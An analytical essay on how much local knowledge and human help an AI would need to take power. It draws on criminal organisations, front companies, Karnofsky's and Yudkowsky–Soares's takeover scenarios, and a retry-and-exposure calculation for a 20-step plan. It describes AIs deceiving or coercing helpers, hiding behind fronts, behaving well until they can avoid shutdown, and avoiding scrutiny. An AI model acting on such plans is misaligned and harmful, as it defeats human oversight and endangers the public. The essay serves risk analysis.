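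The contact hardly needed to check the work, because one of the men filmed the fire and the news reported it. It is generally easier to confirm from abroad that a building has burned than that one has been built properly. The contact had more trouble controlling the men. Prosecutors described messages in which the contact complained that Earl's men had acted without approval and could have done more damage, and refused to pay as agreed. The men had also left a knife at the scene. Police arrested Earl within weeks, while he was planning to attack a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, and he was sentenced to 17 years in 2025.

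This failed as a way of running an organisation, since nearly everyone involved went to prison after one job. It may still have satisfied the employer, who lost little and could recruit again the next day. Under the incentive formula, the chance of catching a cheat doesn't have to be high if a job costs a few thousand pounds and the employer can afford for most recruits to vanish with the money. An AI with money could afford the same losses. But such a campaign produces damage and fear, and builds nothing the employer can use afterwards.

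### A gang run from prison

Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) has been much better at keeping control over time. Prisoners founded it in São Paulo state in 1993, and its jailed leaders have directed drug sales and discipline outside, largely by mobile phone and through visitors. In May 2006 the PCC set off revolts in more than 70 prisons and attacks on police that nearly shut down the city of São Paulo.

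In *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance*, Benjamin Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis (2019) analysed hundreds of documents that authorities had seized from the PCC. The gang supplied drugs to members on credit, recorded who owed what, and spent part of the profits on benefits for prisoners' families. Members outside knew their own streets and customers, so the leaders didn't need to. The leaders could check the work through the accounts, which showed whether each member had paid. Most punishments for debt or misconduct were mild and non-violent, such as suspension. Lessing and Willis argue that these punishments worked because the gang kept careful records and followed procedures that members thought fair, so even a mild punishment carried a stigma.

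These records matter in large part because the PCC has power inside prisons. A drug dealer in São Paulo can expect to go to prison sooner or later, and the PCC will decide how safe he is there. Suppose a dealer thinks he has a one in three chance of going to prison and would pay $9,000 for the gang's protection inside. The prospect of losing that protection adds $3,000 to the $100 he would otherwise lose if caught cheating. If skipping a job would save him $30, a chance of about 1 per cent of being caught is then enough to deter him. The political economist David Skarbek (2011) gave a similar explanation of how the Mexican Mafia, a Californian prison gang, taxes dealers in Los Angeles whom its leaders have never met.

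The system has weaknesses. Police obtained its documents, and in 2019 the state moved the main leader, Marcos Camacho, and others to stricter federal prisons. The gang seems to have continued without much difficulty, which suggests that members obey its rules and offices as well as particular leaders.

The PCC is the strongest evidence here that people who can't leave a building can govern others outside it. But its leaders had spent years living in prison beside the men they commanded. An AI can't do that, so it would need to control something else that people expected to depend on for a long time. A company that uses software to decide who gets work, credit or housing has a legal version of that power, and an AI that ran the software could use that power until the company stopped it.

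### Front companies

Many workers would refuse to help if they knew who was giving the orders. A front company is a business that hides its owner or its purpose, though it is often genuinely registered and has real employees. Staff follow instructions because they have an ordinary job, and suppliers deal with the company because it pays its bills. The company also has legal standing, which its hidden owner may lack. Southern Ace, a Hong Kong company linked to Le Roux, looked like a trading business, but United Nations investigators reported in 2011 that it had paid for a militia of about 220 men in Somalia.

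The most successful known front may be Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. In 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened the machines it sold to more than 120 countries. Most of the staff didn't know this, and they did their jobs well because they believed in the product. Their belief reduced the principal-agent problem, at least for the visible part of the work.

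Keeping employees ignorant also caused trouble, because people who don't know the real purpose of their work can't protect it and may defeat it by being conscientious. In the 1970s an engineer who suspected a weakness corrected it for customers in Syria, and American intelligence could no longer read Syrian messages. The firm dismissed him. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he had no secret to reveal. His questions after his release drew public attention to the company.

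An AI operating through a front company would have the same difficulty. The company's directors would also have information they could trade to the police, and the courts could punish them as easily as they punished the Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean workers.

### AI-directed labour and industrial growth

This secrecy is unnecessary if companies and governments want AI to direct workers. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue that such direction could start a period of extremely fast growth. In their first stage, AI takes over design, planning and management and tells human workers what to do. They suggest that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots first built by these workers would replace them and build more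 robots. Manufacturing at very small scales would drive the third stage.

There is good evidence that better direction makes physical work more productive. In *Does Management Matter?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The consultants recommended simple practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2011) reports that an American factory near the top of its industry typically makes about twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. In China and India the gap is about fivefold. AI could spread the best factories' practices much faster than consultants can.

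These figures are far short of a tenfold increase, however. Suppose workers spend 40 per cent of their day waiting for instructions, looking for parts or correcting mistakes. If AI eliminated all of this, output would rise by two-thirds. A tenfold increase would be possible this way only if nine-tenths of the day were wasted. Most of the increase would have to come from new designs and machines, and somebody would first have to mine, ship and assemble the materials for them. A tenfold rise in five years means growth of about 58 per cent a year. American industrial production only roughly doubled between 1939 and 1944, even though the government could order factories to change what they made and there were millions of unemployed people to hire. Wartime planners had nothing like advanced AI, as Hadshar and Davidson would point out, but steel and concrete took time for reasons besides poor planning.

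In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, language models didn't help novices complete the core tasks, which suggests that a worker's lack of skill may also limit what can be directed from a distance. A system that watched through a camera and corrected each movement might do much better, particularly with experienced workers.

A lawful employer can get workers to cooperate more easily than a hidden one can. A factory can put supervisors on the floor, pay wages for years and go to court over theft, so it can offer terms like those in the last row of the table. But workers who expect the robots they are building to replace them have less future work to lose and more reason to keep what they know about the job to themselves.

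## How much local knowledge does power need, and how fast could an AI acquire it?

Running a factory well takes a lot of local knowledge. Some writers argue that defeating humanity would take much less, because an AI could make up for its ignorance with numbers, money and hired help. Others expect a lack of knowledge and permission to hold AI back for decades.

### Takeover by digital means

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs without bodies could defeat humanity. He assumes that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate with one another, and asks only whether they could succeed. He also assumes that each copy can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer, but not that it is superintelligent.

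The danger comes from the number of copies. Suppose that training the system takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> a second. The computing that went into training could then run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could pay for more computers by trading and doing research.

The AIs would also need human helpers, whom they could deceive, threaten or win over with promises. Karnofsky thinks they would want an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build weapons without anyone switching them off. A human ally would be the legal owner, so the authorities might not notice. Until the headquarters was ready, the AIs would mostly behave themselves, because people who saw the plan could shut down the data centres.

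Karnofsky says almost nothing about local knowledge. He compares the AIs to a vast number of skilled people on another planet who attack using only the internet. The AIs' human allies would presumably know which buildings were empty and whom to ask for a power connection, so his argument depends heavily on recruitment. The record of Le Roux and Marsalek suggests that an absent employer can find helpers more easily than keep them loyal and quiet.

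However, having many copies might help an AI more than Karnofsky claims. Three hundred million copies is about one for every 27 people on Earth. Hayek's planner couldn't know every place, but an AI could assign a copy to each one. The copies would still learn only from what people told them or did within reach of a network.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable gets the use of 2,000 specialised chips through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverting other people's computers. Its copies later earn wages as remote freelancers, using generated video for job interviews. It befriends lonely people, bribes researchers, supplies criminals with tools, and has an intermediary put robots in a remote barn.

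Sable gets its local knowledge from its customers. Its developer sells it to large companies, which run it on their own networks, and releases a smaller version to the public. Sable can then build a file on everybody. It can't reach some military laboratories because their networks have no outside connection. It also depends on people for years to keep its infrastructure working.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book also cites the real case of Truth Terminal as evidence that an AI can get money. Truth Terminal held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, though its developer controlled the wallet.

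Yudkowsky and Soares present the details of their scenario as illustrations and predict only the ending. They compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish, which will certainly win even though nobody can foresee its moves. In their view, superior skill is enough. Chess is a poor guide to situated knowledge, though, because both players can see the whole board and the pieces always move as directed. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves several questions open, including whether a hostile AI would succeed.

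### The case for slow adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that greater intelligence does not automatically bring power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and say that people gained it through tools and institutions while their brains stayed much the same. On this view, a more capable AI would gain power only as people put it to use, and people can use AI to become more capable themselves.

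Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around the production line and reorganised the work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to be delayed by decades too, partly because much of what an organisation knows is tacit. AI may have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each firm. Privacy rules limit what it can see, and societies won't let it experiment freely on people. AlphaZero learned to play board games in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to "learn by doing".

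In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They were replying partly to Scott Alexander, who sees self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

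The history of electricity may also be a poor guide. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a technology can start gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. An electric motor, for example, couldn't look for a way round a factory owner who refused to install it.

A later exchange narrows the disagreement. Thompson (2026) asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its risks could grow quickly. They replied that the two arguments are separate, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They rely on better defences to stop attackers. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection from sabotage, but it does limit how soon an AI could direct a bank or a ministry from the inside.

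They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues counts slightly against this prediction, but the sums were too small to settle it.

### Winning and then surviving

An AI that defeated its opponents would still need electricity and spare parts. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could sustain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his middle estimate is 50 years.

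Lee's best argument concerns tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which setting prevents a fault in one machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable. She also expects a capable AI to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her reply is plausible for a valuable factory with willing owners, but weaker for a plant whose staff have left after a fight, since each mistake may damage a machine that nobody can replace.

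Lee and Cotra agree that AI could direct people sooner than it could replace them. Workers with cameras and earpieces could supply hands and eyes while the AI supplied the expertise, an extreme form of the AI-directed labour that Forethought expects. They disagree about how many workers this would take. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when its machinery breaks. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people now but thinks a heavily automated economy might need only thousands. An AI could perhaps recruit or coerce thousands of people. If it needed tens of millions, a takeover that wrecked society would wreck the AI too, so it would have to keep a large part of society working and reasonably willing to cooperate.

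### Twenty steps and three tries

Suppose an AI's plan has 20 steps, such as renting a building, getting a power connection and hiring a technician. It knows each place fairly well, so each step succeeds nine times in ten. The chance that all 20 succeed is

0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12

A plan that looks sound at every step fails about seven times in eight. Now let the AI try each step up to three times. If the tries are independent, it fails all three only once in a thousand, and the chance of completing the plan is

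(1 − 0.1<sup>3</sup>)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.98

This is a good reason to think that persistence can make up for a lack of local knowledge. The AI knows no more about the places than before, but it can keep trying after it gets something wrong.

Real attempts are often not independent, however. If the AI is wrong about who issues permits, three letters to the wrong office will all fail, and other copies of the same model may make the same mistake. A failed attempt can also put people on their guard, as the "Jupiter" payments did at the New York Fed.

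The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that each failure has some chance of alerting somebody who then stops the whole plan, and that the AI otherwise gets up to three tries at each step.

| Chance that a failure exposes the plan | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 12% |

More tries wouldn't help the AI much, but better local knowledge would. At a 50 per cent chance of exposure, even unlimited tries would leave its chance of completing the plan at about 34 per cent. If it got each step right 99 times in 100, it would complete the plan 82 per cent of the time with a single try at each step.

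The chance of exposure varies from step to step. A landlord who turns down a tenant has no reason to tell anyone, but an official who turns down a bribe may call the police. Local knowledge is therefore worth most where a mistake would attract attention, partly because it includes knowing whom not to ask. Sable's caution in the book is consistent with this, since it leaves a famous mathematical problem unsolved to avoid drawing scrutiny.

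An AI could also run ten such plans in different cities. If each had an independent 12 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about 73 per cent of the time. But the police in one city can warn the others, and ten plans by copies of one model are likely to share features. People often miss warnings, though, as the Philadelphia police did with Claude's false tip.

### What speed can't shorten

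Suppose each of the 20 steps also requires a reply that takes three days, and each step depends on the one before. Waiting for replies then takes 60 days. A person who also needed two days of thought per step would take 100 days. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would cut the 40 days of thinking to about an hour, but it would still wait 60 days. If one try in ten fails and the AI has to write again, the average wait rises to about 67 days.

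Reading, planning and drafting can go much faster, and copies of an AI can work in parallel. A thousand copies that each spend a month in a different town gain about 83 years of experience between them, but passing that experience on to one another is hard. The fictional AI Sable can do this easily because its copies work like "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", in a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Existing models can't merge their experience so completely, so a copy has to leave notes that the others can find and use.

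Notes work well for general lessons, such as asking for a list of the kitchen equipment before ordering eggs. They are less useful for facts about a single place. A copy working in Naples can't find out whom to ring there from another copy's notes on the planning office in Gdańsk. Favours are also hard to pass on, unless the people who owe them accept all the copies as the same partner.

The AI could avoid some of the waiting by writing to 20 landlords at once or choosing suppliers who answer immediately. As more firms let software answer their messages, replies that now take three days might take seconds. But a lorry still has to cross Poland, concrete has to harden, and a shop has to open before anyone knows whether customers will come. Even a hostile AI that ignored the ethical limits on experiments would have to wait for the results.

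The AI's opponents also face delays, because police need evidence and warrants and ministries have to hold meetings. Sixty days is a long time only if somebody is already looking for the AI.

### Knowledge and authority that people hand over

People already tell AI systems about their circumstances, often in more detail than a stranger could get by asking. But the need for both retries and waiting is based on the assumption that the AI is an outsider who has to find everything out, and Chollet's objection to a brain in a jar is based on a similar one.

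Someone in a dispute with a landlord may give a chatbot the lease, the letters, and photographs of the damp. If Irena at the electricity company asked one to tidy up her monthly list, she might mention that the list must leave out everyone whose fax number is 999. That one sentence would give the model information that an agent might never have worked out from the program. Gdańsk's planning director might even explain what she owes the architect when asking for help with a delicate email.

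More than a billion people now use AI. OpenAI reported that about 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT by July 2025, and that more than 70 per cent of their messages were unrelated to work. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against reading too much into such totals, citing a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That was a fair point about productivity, though the figures are now old. The short time people spend using AI matters less for local knowledge, because a user can explain a family quarrel or a firm's finances in ten minutes.

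Firms are also connecting their records to AI models. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way for models to reach files, databases and other programs, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A company that connects its email, contracts and customer records gives an agent much of the context that METR's developers had trouble explaining. The agent still misses conversations in the corridor, and staff can restrict its access to the records.

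People also give AI systems authority. Robinhood's customers can let agents trade for them, and armed forces have used AI to help choose targets. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement. Rama remained legally responsible for it, so the appointment was partly symbolic. But an official who approves all of a system's recommendations without checking them has given it most of the decision, even if it has no title.

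If this continues, the contents of the training text will matter less. A model needs enough general knowledge to understand the information it gets from a user or a database, and today's models have that in most fields. It gets the particular facts in context, along with the standing of the user or employer it works for. Karnofsky expected something like this. In his main scenario, people spread AI through the economy themselves because it is profitable, which leaves the AIs little to seize.

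This doesn't yet let any one AI see the whole of society. Normally, only the copy helping Irena can see her sentence. OpenAI and Anthropic may train new models on consumers' chats unless the user objects, but by default they don't train on business customers' data. The developers hold far more of this information than any copy of their models does. Sable can build a file on everyone only because its copies secretly coordinate and pool what they learn. Karnofsky goes further and assumes that AIs across the world would cooperate, including the ones people would use to defend themselves. That is a bigger assumption than any he makes about money or helpers.

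### What people can withhold or withdraw

People can withhold local knowledge from an AI by keeping quiet, talking in person or leaving a database unconnected. In 2023 Samsung restricted its staff's use of chatbots after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT, and Italy's privacy regulator had the service blocked there for about a month. In 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service, stopped other companies' software from copying its customers' messages in bulk. An opponent can also supply false information, which may do more harm than silence because it gives the AI no sign that anything is missing.

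Authority is easier to withdraw than knowledge. A bank can cancel an agent's access in minutes, but it can't erase copies of its customer list that others have kept. Still, much of that knowledge would go out of date. Within a year, staff would have moved jobs and prices would have changed, and the AI would need someone willing to tell it what was new.

Withdrawing a system also gets harder the longer people rely on it. The electricity company could switch off its agent tomorrow, while Irena still works there and remembers how to do the list by hand. Ten years after she retires, the company would still have the legal right to switch the agent off, but it might have nobody who knows which households must keep their power.
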